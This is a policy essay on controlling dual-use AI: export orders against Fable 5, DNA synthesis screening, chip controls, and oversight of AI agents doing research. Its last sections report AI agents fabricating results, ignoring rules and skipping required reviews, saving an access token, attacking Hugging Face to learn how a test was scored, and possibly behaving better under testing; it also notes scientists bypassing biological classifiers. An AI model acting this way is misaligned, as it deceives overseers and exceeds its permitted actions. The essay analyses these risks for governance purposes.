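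Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. If the bypass was as serious as Sacks claimed, it was reasonable to withhold the product for 18 days to close it. If Anthropic was right, the government had taken a product away from hundreds of millions of people to remove an ability they could get elsewhere, and had left programmers with a slightly worse tool. The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of the bypass, but officials may have had information they did not release.

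### Is using a model an export?

Export law usually deals with a thing that goes from one person to another. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be controlling when it restricts a model: the weights, the model's answers, and remote access to the model. The weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself, but they stay on the company's servers when a customer uses the model. The answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build something the rules already cover, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Remote access is the hardest to fit under the law, and the June order covered it.

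The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Commerce relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence in specified countries, including China and Russia, but restricted foreign nationals from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither provision settles whether a person who types a question and reads the answer has received an export.

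The deemed export rules apply when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreigner in the US. A user of Fable 5 sees none of its weights or code. In 2016 the department said that potential access to technology is not a release, and it had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The US House passed a bill in January 2026 to cover remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reported in November that the bill had not become law.

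The department's best reply is that a user can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But with enough effort, programmers can also work out source code from a finished program, yet the deemed export rules exclude finished programs. The Harvard Law Review argues that it would be odd to treat one kind of laborious copying as a release and not the other.

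The encryption cases help Anthropic and its users less than they might seem to. The courts never settled whether governments can control intangible code, since the Ninth Circuit withdrew its ruling and the Sixth Circuit left the question open. Officials acted as if governments could, and Hoefer writes that the 1990s debates settled that they can. The cases also concerned source code, which programmers write and read. Model weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads to learn an idea, so they are harder to call speech. A model's answers are readable text, and a user's right to receive them may be the stronger claim.

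On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued over the order, arguing among other things that the models and their answers are informational materials that the government can't restrict this way. The government lifted the controls a week later. That probably leaves a court with little to decide, much as the January 2000 rules did in Bernstein's case.

There was still no general licensing rule for the use of AI models by early December. In November, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers. It restricts supplying chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and some other countries. WilmerHale calls this a significant exception to the bureau's earlier position on cloud computing, and doubts that the law clearly allows all of it. The rule could affect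 a data centre whose customer trains models for a Chinese company, but it doesn't require a licence to let someone use a model. It also repealed the 2025 control on model weights, so fewer export controls now apply to models, although BIS can still impose licence requirements on individual companies through "is informed" letters.

Officials can send a single letter quickly, which matters if a real danger appears suddenly. But other developers can't learn from it how to avoid receiving one themselves. Anthropic and Rozenshtein both want a defined legal process. The government's supporters also have reason to want one, because a court might reject the legal theory behind the June order the next time officials rely on it.

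### How far the comparison with encryption goes

Girnus told his followers in June that earlier attempts to limit exports of software, such as encryption, had generally failed. That is a fair summary of the 1990s, but some of the reasons those attempts failed don't apply to a model like Fable 5.

Encryption is mainly defensive. It can hide a criminal's messages, but it doesn't break into anything, and most of its users were protecting themselves from crime and spying. An unrestricted Mythos 5 can find a flaw in someone else's system and write the code to exploit it, so the case for controlling it is stronger than it was for encryption. But the model is valuable to defenders too, and the June order cut off Anthropic's defensive partners for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights could also have barred some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

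Encryption software was small and easy to re-create. In 1995 programmers fitted a working version of RSA into a few lines of code and printed it on T-shirts. A frontier model takes enormous computing power to train, and its developer can keep the only copy. Anthropic turned off Fable 5 worldwide within hours, which nobody could have done to the encryption program PGP. Officials also deal with only a handful of companies, and those companies can see how customers use their models.

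The same feature makes a weakened version less dangerous in the long run. Fable 5 was a little like Netscape's export browser, since the public got a restricted version and trusted users could have the full-strength one. But the weak encryption modes stayed in other people's software for 15 years, while Anthropic replaced its filter for every user in about two weeks. Anthropic can loosen the filter just as easily if it proves too strict.

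Sorting users by nationality remains as awkward as it was for Netscape. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that companies might have to trace every internal tool that sends requests to a controlled model and check whether any of those requests come from foreign employees. Developers could build identity checks in advance, so that a future order would not have to shut out every user. Such checks would reduce users' privacy somewhat, and a foreign intelligence service could probably get around them by borrowing an American's account.

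Open-weight models bring back the main problem that encryption export controls faced in the 1990s, but with a delay, because they lag behind the best models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Its 2024 estimate, which used a different method, was about a year. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, and US export law can't make them stop.

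These are averages for general ability, and the lag for a particular task can be quite different. If Anthropic's tests are right, there was no lag for the flaws in the Amazon report, because Kimi K2.7 could already find them. The lag might be longer than average for Mythos 5's most advanced abilities. To know whether a control will achieve anything, officials need to test the best models available abroad for the specific ability they are worried about.

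Whether officials should consider foreign availability is disputed. Hoefer contrasts two approaches. Under one, the government restricts a model only if it adds substantially to what an adversary can already do. Under the other, a dangerous ability is enough to justify restriction, whatever else is available. The second approach is easier to administer and lets officials act before an ability spreads too widely to contain. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive ability, so this approach could justify restricting almost all of them. Clinton's 1996 order on encryption took the second approach, and the government had largely abandoned it within about three years.

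The first approach is better for AI, with some allowance for uncertainty when the possible harm is very large. Under it, a licence requirement can realistically delay access by months, and how useful that delay is depends on who can use the model in the meantime. If defenders can use it to repair their software before attackers have a similar one, even a three-month delay could prevent a lot of damage. If a control shuts out defenders as well, the flaws will remain when an open-weight model catches up. Lutnick's letter of 26 June therefore set a better policy than the one of 12 June.

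Such orders would also work better with an end date. The June order had none, and the encryption controls outlasted much of their usefulness partly because exporters had to persuade officials to remove them. The 2025 rule was better designed in this respect, because it would have stopped controlling a closed model once a more powerful open-weight model appeared. Officials could do the same for a single dangerous ability, lifting the control when independent testers find that ability in a model anyone can download.

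## Controlling the physical step instead of the knowledge

An export control on an AI model achieves little once people can download an equivalent. In biology, a government can leave the knowledge open and control the materials instead, because anyone who wants to make a virus needs a sample of it or DNA to build it from.

Nuclear policy mostly controls the physical step rather than the knowledge. Pathogens are harder to control than enriched uranium because they reproduce and fit in a small vial, but the US has still put controls on possessing dangerous pathogens and buying synthetic DNA.

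### Who may hold a dangerous pathogen

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with ties to white supremacist groups, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial collection. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for using a false letterhead. Congress responded in 1996 with rules on shipping such agents, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 it extended the rules to possession and use.

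The CDC and the Department of Agriculture now run the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers about 60 organisms and toxins that threaten people, animals or crops. A laboratory must register before holding any of them, and government inspectors visit it. The FBI checks the background of everyone who will have access. Officials must approve each transfer between laboratories in advance, and the recipient must be registered for that agent. Laboratories must report any theft, loss or release.

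Someone who knowingly possesses a listed agent without registration can go to prison for up to five years. The maximum is ten years for people the law bars from having these agents, such as those with serious criminal convictions. The Congressional Research Service identifies no other overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties. The rules have made research more expensive, but they apply to everyone in the country, including companies that take no federal money.

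These controls don't stop someone with authorised access. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from a scientist at an Army laboratory who was allowed to work with the bacteria. The rules also rely on a list, which won't include a new organism.

Synthetic DNA created a further gap, because a laboratory that can order DNA doesn't necessarily need a pathogen sample from someone else (DiEuliis, 2017, *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited*). Officials therefore had to consider the companies that make DNA as well as the laboratories that store pathogens. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces US screening back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis.

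### Checking an order for DNA

Many laboratories buy custom DNA from specialist companies. The customer sends a sequence as a text file, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) calls these companies "the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists".

When an order arrives, screening software compares the requested sequence with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The company also checks that the customer is who they claim to be. If the software flags the sequence, the company looks into why the customer wants it, then fills the order, asks more questions or refuses. It keeps a record and may alert the authorities.

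Suppose a university team developing a vaccine orders a gene from a listed virus. The gene company's software flags the order, and the company contacts the university, whose biosafety officer confirms that the project is genuine. The company then ships the gene, perhaps a few days late. If a stranger with no laboratory ordered the same gene and couldn't explain why, the company would refuse. Most orders raise no flag, so most customers should hardly notice the screening.

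The industry began this work itself. Epstein and colleagues report that private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s for companies to use voluntarily. In 2009 a consortium of suppliers adopted a common protocol for checking sequences and customers, keeping records and contacting the authorities, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Federal guidance followed in 2010 and was also voluntary.

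Some suppliers skip voluntary screening to save money, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) notes that the market then favours them over competitors that bear its modest cost. In 2024 the White House tried to correct this with a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. But suppliers vouched for their own compliance, and in May 2025 the Trump administration ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

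The framework also had to deal with the limits of a list. It at first defined sequences of concern by their resemblance to agents the government already regulated, but from 13 October 2026 suppliers were to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. Ram reported that, eleven days before that date, the government had still not issued the guidance suppliers needed to apply the new standard.

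### The policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. The policy came out 15 months after the deadline in the 2025 executive order and will take full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, describes it in detail in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

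Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another institution, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The same applies to benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, using a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

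NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and test the screening systems and suppliers. Verified systems will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

The penalties resemble those in the July policy on pathogen research, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

Independent testing is the biggest improvement. Under the 2024 framework, a customer had to trust a supplier's claim that its screening worked, much as the public often has to trust an AI developer's claims about its safeguards. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, says that Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

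Endy was less sure that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only in the US and only to new benchtop machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in use, but doesn't require them to. A future administration could revise the policy without Congress's approval.

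### Buyers without federal money

NTI mainly criticizes the policy for not covering privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells to both universities and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but it doesn't have to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

This gap matters more here than in the July policy. An institution that takes federal grants has much to lose, and officials already know who it is. The person it is most important for screening to stop may have no grant or institution, and the November policy does not require suppliers to check that person's order.

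Many of the people a wider rule would affect have asked for one. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, security experts and former White House officials published an open letter on 3 June 2026 calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They wanted Congress to cover the equipment as well as the orders.

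Both industries have something to gain from the proposal. Suppliers that already screen would no longer lose business to rivals that don't. AI companies would have another check, run by others, behind their own safeguards. The Congressional Research Service notes that the November policy puts duties on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on those who develop AI models or biological design tools. The AI executives therefore gave up very little by signing the letter, though their interest doesn't make the proposal wrong.

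Hopkins (2026) warns in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Large suppliers might, for example, favour standards that small competitors struggle to meet. This risk is a good reason for NIST to keep control of the tests, but a weak reason to leave private orders unscreened.

Two bills would extend screening to the whole US market. Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar sponsored S. 3741, and the House has a bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Neither had become law by mid-November 2026, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

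NTI wants the sponsors to combine the bills and try to get the combined bill enacted early in the next Congress. Its preferred version would cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, whoever the customer is. The Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years. NIST would test screening systems against AI-designed sequences.

A US law still wouldn't bind a foreign company selling to foreign customers. Hopkins thinks access to the American market could persuade many suppliers abroad to adopt screening anyway. This is plausible for a company that sells to American universities, but one with no American customers would need a rule from its own government. Hopkins also describes parallel efforts in the UK, the European Union and New Zealand.

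### Why screening suits AI-designed biology

A sequence is only data until somebody makes it, and the supplier can check it at that point without knowing whether a virologist, a student or an AI model designed it. The screening software examines the finished design, so unlike the attestations in the July policy, screening doesn't depend on an investigator's forecast.

Refusing a synthesis order can also work after the knowledge has spread, because a customer can know a sequence without having the molecule. Redacting the bird flu papers could not have worked at that point.

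Screening also interferes less with useful research than removing viral data from a model's training does. Vaccine designers can use the full model and have to explain their work only when they order something sensitive.

The hard part of screening is recognizing dangerous sequences, because a model may produce one that does the same thing as a known toxin but doesn't look much like it. The Congressional Research Service cites a NIST warning that current screening tools might not detect some new designs. This is why the move from screening for resemblance to screening for function matters, although predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does is much harder than finding a match on a list. Suppliers can at least update their software when researchers find a weakness. The 2025 *Science* study on AI-designed proteins, whose sensitive data IBBIS now manages, led several developers to improve their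 tools before it appeared.

Even strong supporters of screening don't assume it will always work. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to be screening by 2030, and 90 percent to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. But *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) acknowledges that advances in AI and biology could make screening less robust than hoped. Sentinel is therefore starting to work on other physical steps, including contract laboratories, automated laboratories and supplies of live pathogens. It also wants better ways to report warning signs to the police, since refusing an order doesn't stop the customer from trying something else.

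Gronvall, too, regards screening as necessary but only one measure among many. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether a pandemic starts in a laboratory or in nature.

### Where there is no supplier

Other dual-use fields differ in how much they depend on materials that someone can control. The table gives rough judgements because nobody has measured this dependence.

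| Danger | Physical step | How much of the problem a control could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Nearly all |
| Listed pathogens | A sample, or DNA to make one | Most, but not misuse by people with authorised access |
| AI-designed pathogens | Making the DNA or RNA | Most, if all suppliers screen and their software recognises new designs |
| Chemical weapons | Precursor chemicals | A large part, though many precursors have ordinary uses |
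| Software attacks | None specific to the attack | Almost none |
| Building a frontier AI model | Advanced chips | A large part, but less over time for any given ability |
| Using an open-weight model | A server or an ordinary computer | Very little |

Chemistry is fairly similar to biology in that anyone who wanted to make the molecules the toxicity models proposed would have needed the right starting materials. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, member countries declare certain chemicals and precursors and accept inspections. But members can be slow to update the lists. They added the Novichok nerve agents only in 2019, the year after a Novichok attack in Salisbury, England.

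Software attacks have no equivalent step. When a model writes code that exploits a flaw, that code is already the weapon, and the user can send it anywhere in seconds. Attackers need computers and internet connections, and they often rent servers. But while a DNA supplier can read the sequence in an order, a hosting company can't tell from a server order what code the customer will run. It can cut off a customer who attacks someone, but usually only after the attack has begun.

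In cybersecurity, the closest equivalent to a DNA supplier is the company that runs the AI model, since it can see a request and refuse it. But this is managed access rather than a physical control, and it doesn't work if the attacker uses an open-weight model. The remaining defense is to repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. A policy that treated DNA screening as a general answer to AI misuse would therefore leave out cybersecurity.

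Obtaining chips is a physical step, but it comes earlier in the process. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which only a few factories can make, and the US has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Running a finished model takes far fewer. One or two servers are enough for many large open-weight models, and a laptop can run the smaller ones. Chip controls can delay the creation of a dangerous model and limit how many copies someone runs at once, but they can't stop a person from using one that is already public.

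Chip controls also become less able to restrict any particular ability as training methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. After two years at that rate, a developer would need only an eighth as many chips to match a model that now takes a huge data centre to train. Chip controls are most useful for delaying the most advanced models, and governments would have to use the delay to prepare for the same abilities in models that almost anyone can run.

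## When an AI system does the research

Unlike DNA order screening, which a supplier can do without knowing who designed the sequence, project review depends on people who plan an experiment, describe it to others and answer for the result. AI systems now do part of that work, and in some computational projects nearly all of it.

### What project review takes for granted

Under the U.S. Government's 2026 policy, a proposal names the investigator and other key personnel, and the investigator must tell the funding agency if the aims, the people or the institution change. The university vouches for the investigator's answers, and an outside panel has about 90 days to review a risky project. These rules suit a laboratory where a few people carry out experiments they chose months earlier.

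The policy defines key personnel as "individuals who contribute in a substantive, measurable way" to a project. An AI system that picks the experiments contributes at least that much, but it isn't an individual. Naming it on a form would achieve little, since nobody can fine it or bar it from funding. The investigator therefore remains responsible for everything the system does, and that responsibility is hard to meet when many systems are running at once. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), a news account of OpenAI's own figures, reports that two-thirds of the company's researchers ran four or more AI agents at once at busy times. A professor with four junior colleagues also answers for several experiments, but she can expect one of them to tell her if something looks dangerous.

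Plans also change faster when an AI system does the research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents six days to answer research questions about machine learning. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Another tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. Biologists usually change their plans over weeks, which leaves time to ask whether the new plan needs another review.

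AI agents can do a lot of research during a 90-day review. According to Infobae, OpenAI's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per calendar day in October. At that rate, one researcher's agents would complete more than 500 working days before the review ended. An hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's. Cells also grow no faster when an AI system designs the experiment, so the mismatch between review time and research speed is greatest for research done entirely on computers, which the pathogen policy mostly doesn't regulate.

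Dual-use research policy relies on the investigator to notice when a project becomes dangerous. This assumes that somebody in the laboratory knows what the research has found, which is the hardest assumption to replace when an AI system does the research. In the system described in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), agents write papers for a shared archive, another agent reviews them, and later agents read and build on the accepted papers. People can read the archive, but the research continues even if nobody does.

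*A Society of Researchers* (2026) goes further, proposing that AI agents act as principal investigators and compete for computing power, with a human governing by deciding how to allocate it. The human's job would be closer to a funding agency's than a scientist's. She could say how much computing power each project received, but she couldn't honestly attest to what the experiments might produce unless she also studied them.

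### How much AI systems do unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

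These are OpenAI's own estimates, and part of the increase may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae reports that researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights.

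In case studies published in July and revised in August, Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could handle a whole research project. Each agent got a question from an unpublished paper, $3,000 of credit for running the AI model, and additional computing for experiments. The agents searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. But the researchers who wrote the unpublished papers graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference and rejected both.

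The agents started with sensible hypotheses, then abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and continued in the same direction. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions. Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI system had written them, and developers have since released stronger models.

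A larger study with newer models reached a similar result. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists for 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and the conditions a good answer must meet. Most of the scientists were connected with US national laboratories. Nine agents each attempted all 15. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed a research integrity check, most often because they reported work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

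The figure of 114 is less damning than it looks. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) explains that a single mismatch on any counted item could make a paper fail the integrity check. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also an AI model, and it graded its own papers along with the others, passing 11 of its 15 on integrity. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' logs and found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. In five cases subordinate agents had invented or misreported something, and the supervising agent caught it every time. Together, the two studies show that an agent's account of its work needs checking, but not that agents routinely set out to deceive.

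*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the largest experiment so far, in which 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in 12 weeks and reviewed one another's work. Kiến Thức's *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ* (2026) reports that rechecking serious criticisms by running the code reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. In a blind comparison, the agents' studies did better than human ones on experimental design and caution, but worse on novelty and importance. The organisers couldn't fully verify how much humans had intervened.

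So the systems are better at carrying out research than at choosing what to study. For dual-use work this is only mildly reassuring, because the dangerous question is often obvious. Many people had wondered whether H5N1 could spread between mammals before two laboratories found out, and the hard part was doing the experiments. None of these studies involved a physical laboratory, though, so they don't show how well an AI system could do such experiments.

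### Finding flaws in widely used software

Agents do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and finding software flaws is often such a task. Suppose an agent is looking for flaws in an open-source library that thousands of products use to open image files. It reads the code to find places where the program might mishandle a damaged file. Then it builds such a file and opens it to see whether the program crashes. If it does, the agent works out how serious the flaw is, writes a fix and confirms that the same file no longer causes a crash.

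The volunteers who maintain the library want all of this, and an attacker wants all of it except the repair. If a developer sells a model that can't do the most dangerous steps, it will also be less useful to the volunteers. If the model can't test whether a suspected flaw is real, they will receive many reports of flaws that don't exist. If it can't judge how serious a flaw is, they won't know which of 200 to repair first.

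Even a model that only fixed security flaws would help attackers, because anyone can compare the fixed code with the old version, see what changed and attack people who haven't updated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists racing to exploit newly fixed flaws among the methods of criminals who have used AI.

As a partial exception, a model could rewrite the library in a programming language that prevents many memory errors, which would remove a whole class of flaws without anyone finding them individually. This is worth doing, but it takes a lot of work and testing, and it doesn't prevent other mistakes, such as a missing password check.

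Project review wouldn't help much in this example. Any sensible committee would approve a proposal to look for flaws in an image library, because the public benefit is obvious. The hazard is the list of specific, unrepaired flaws that the research later produces.

Security researchers already handle flaws like those on that list by telling the maintainers privately and commonly giving them about 90 days before publishing. This works better than redacting the bird flu papers could have, because the flaws only have to stay secret until people install the repairs. But it depends on people finding flaws slowly. If an agent finds several hundred in a week, a few volunteers can't repair them all in 90 days, and another agent may find the same ones in the meantime. Money and help for maintainers may therefore matter as much as limits on the model.

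### Vetted users and automatic checks

Developers can't offer the defensive ability without the offensive one, so they have tried to choose who gets both. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that defenders could look for flaws before similar models became widely available. OpenAI's public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. Both are forms of managed access, like the controlled database for DNA screening research, but they give users an ability instead of data.

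The other main response is a classifier, a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Developers also search stored conversations for patterns they would miss by reviewing a single request. The contents of an Anthropic risk report list both among the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, along with access controls, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and security for the model's weights.

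| | Project review | Vetted access | Checks on each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers or software examine | A plan | A person or organisation | A request and its answer |
| Likely mistakes | Overlooking a risky proposal, or failing to foresee a result | Trusting someone with hidden aims | Blocking harmless work, or passing harmful work that looks ordinary |
| Measuring the mistakes | Very difficult | Possible only if misuse comes to light | Possible for the kinds of request in the test |
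| Burden on scientists | Weeks or months for a risky project | An application, then little | Seconds, but refusals can recur throughout a project |
| Who answers for a mistake | The investigator and institution | The user and the developer | Mainly the developer |

Request checks have the best-measured error rates, but even a low rate can produce many mistakes. Suppose one request in 10,000 belongs to a harmful project, and a classifier blocks 95 percent of harmful requests and 1 percent of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would block 95 harmful ones, miss five, and block about 10,000 harmless ones. About 99 percent of the blocked requests would be harmless.

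Nobody can do the same calculation for project review, because there is no count of the dangerous proposals that reviewers never saw. But project reviewers have the advantage of seeing the purpose of the work. A classifier may receive only a question about one step, which could belong to a vaccine study or a weapon.

In September, Anthropic reported that working scientists had bypassed its biological safeguards while pursuing dual-use research. The company concluded from these cases that a classifier can't reliably tell what a user intends in highly technical work, so it can't by itself both prevent harm and allow the benefits. Anthropic now thinks the only safe way to provide advanced biological capabilities is to limit them to trusted users.

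That is probably right about classifiers, but it relies heavily on deciding whom to trust, which Anthropic's own historical example shows is difficult. The Soviet Biopreparat programme developed biological weapons with thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Interviews and background checks could have found nearly all of them sincere. Anyone vetting users today therefore has to consider who runs and pays for a research programme, as well as the person asking the questions.

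Vetting can also fail because the screening is inadequate. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped someone seeking help with known weapons.

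Anthropic disclosed the gap in its own report, but two safeguards that should have backed each other up were weak for the same people at the same time. When Fouchier estimated laboratory risk, he had overlooked the possibility that safeguards could be weak together.

Accountability is the weakest part of the developers' approach. A university that hides a dangerous project can lose its federal funding, but nothing comparable happens to an AI company whose classifier misses one. Scientists also have little protection from mistaken refusals. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company couldn't determine whether the research it had found was legitimate, and shut it down. Caution was reasonable with dangerous pathogens, and the users had broken other rules. But a company shouldn't make the final decision on whether a laboratory may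 continue legitimate work. Even the National Security Agency's voluntary scheme for encryption papers in the 1980s included an appeals committee.

A better system would combine the methods. A vetted laboratory could register a project with a reviewer, and the developer's software could compare each request with the registration. A team that registered a vaccine project on one virus would get few refusals on that subject, while an unexpected question about another virus would go to a person. Scientists would describe their work once instead of defending each request. DNA screening would remain as a separate check in case the software and the reviewer both missed something.

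### Easier to supervise, easier to copy

AI systems are easier to control than human researchers in some ways. A developer can train a model to refuse certain work, and every copy on its servers will have had the same training, whereas no government could make all virologists equally reluctant to do that work. Nobody can take back what a virologist has learned, but a developer can withdraw access to a model, as Anthropic did within hours of receiving the June 2026 export order.

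Another advantage is that a computer can record every command an agent gives, whereas a laboratory notebook contains only what a scientist chose to write down. In the experiment with 936 agents, a ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from, and Maier notes that the whole archive is public. An investigator could trace a suspicious result back step by step.

Somebody still has to examine the records, and there are too many for people to read. Automated checking is fairly quick. Lee and colleagues needed about 63 hours to evaluate work that had taken their agents 1,943 hours to produce, or about 3 percent as long. But AI reviewers don't always distinguish serious flaws from minor ones. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the flaws that human experts found but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents treated all the criticisms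 as about equally important. Logging also conflicts with privacy, because companies doing confidential research may not want the developer to keep a copy of the records.

All these advantages depend on the developer controlling the model. A stolen vial contains one strain of one pathogen, but someone who steals an AI model's weights gets everything the model can do, and can run many copies, keep no logs and train away the refusals. The same is true of anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Every other safeguard therefore depends on keeping the weights secure, and a developer that spends heavily on classifiers but little on preventing theft has its priorities wrong.

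The breadth of a general-purpose model makes its theft worse, because someone who stole it to find software flaws would also get whatever it can do in biology and chemistry. That breadth also complicates review. A university's review entity needs members who understand the life sciences, but the same model may work on a biological virus and a bank's network on the same day, and no existing committee covers both.

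Developers can restrict one field at a time, though this has its own drawbacks. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the ability of Fable 5, the version on general sale, to do advanced AI research. The restriction was meant to slow dangerous progress, but it also kept independent researchers from measuring that progress. Kirgis and colleagues were seeking access to the model for later experiments, and a vetted access programme should grant such requests quickly.

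### When the researcher is the hazard

DURC policy is mainly about what other people might do with a result. It treats the scientist as someone who can recognise the danger and report it. The government guards against dishonest and careless scientists with audits, penalties, and background checks for people who handle select agents, but it assumes that a scientist who signs a research plan will broadly try to follow it. An AI system doing the research might pursue a different plan, and biology has no precedent for laboratory equipment that could do that.

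OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity test, apparently to learn how the test was scored, according to an investigation by METR. A dual-use review of the test would have considered what the agents might discover and who might misuse it. But the agents caused harm through the way they did the work, before there was any result to misuse.

Most departures from instructions are more mundane. Kirgis and colleagues describe "instruction drift", in which agents acknowledged rules at the start and later ignored them. The agents exceeded page limits, skipped a required review, and cut short their exploration. One also saved an access token, which works like a password, in the project's files, though nothing suggests that it meant to cause trouble. But an agent that forgets a page limit after three days could also forget an instruction to avoid a certain kind of experiment.

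For this reason, operators shouldn't rely on an agent to remember important limits. If an agent doesn't need the internet, they should disconnect it instead of telling it to stay offline. If it is allowed to design DNA but not to order any, they shouldn't give it the means to pay.

The nearest human equivalent is a trusted insider, such as the Army scientist whom the FBI held responsible for the anthrax letters. Laboratories limit the risk from insiders by checking their histories and having them work in pairs. Pairing works because two colleagues are unlikely to have the same secret intention. Two copies of one AI model may well share a fault, so a developer that uses a model to monitor itself gets less protection than it might expect. But the developer can learn something about every copy by testing one, whereas a background check covers only one scientist. However, a model may behave better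 when it recognises a test.

### Can a modestly aligned system be safe enough?

Many current AI agents usually follow instructions and refuse clearly harmful requests, but sometimes take shortcuts or ignore a rule during a long task. Whether such an agent should do dual-use research depends on how much the arrangements around it can make up for these faults.

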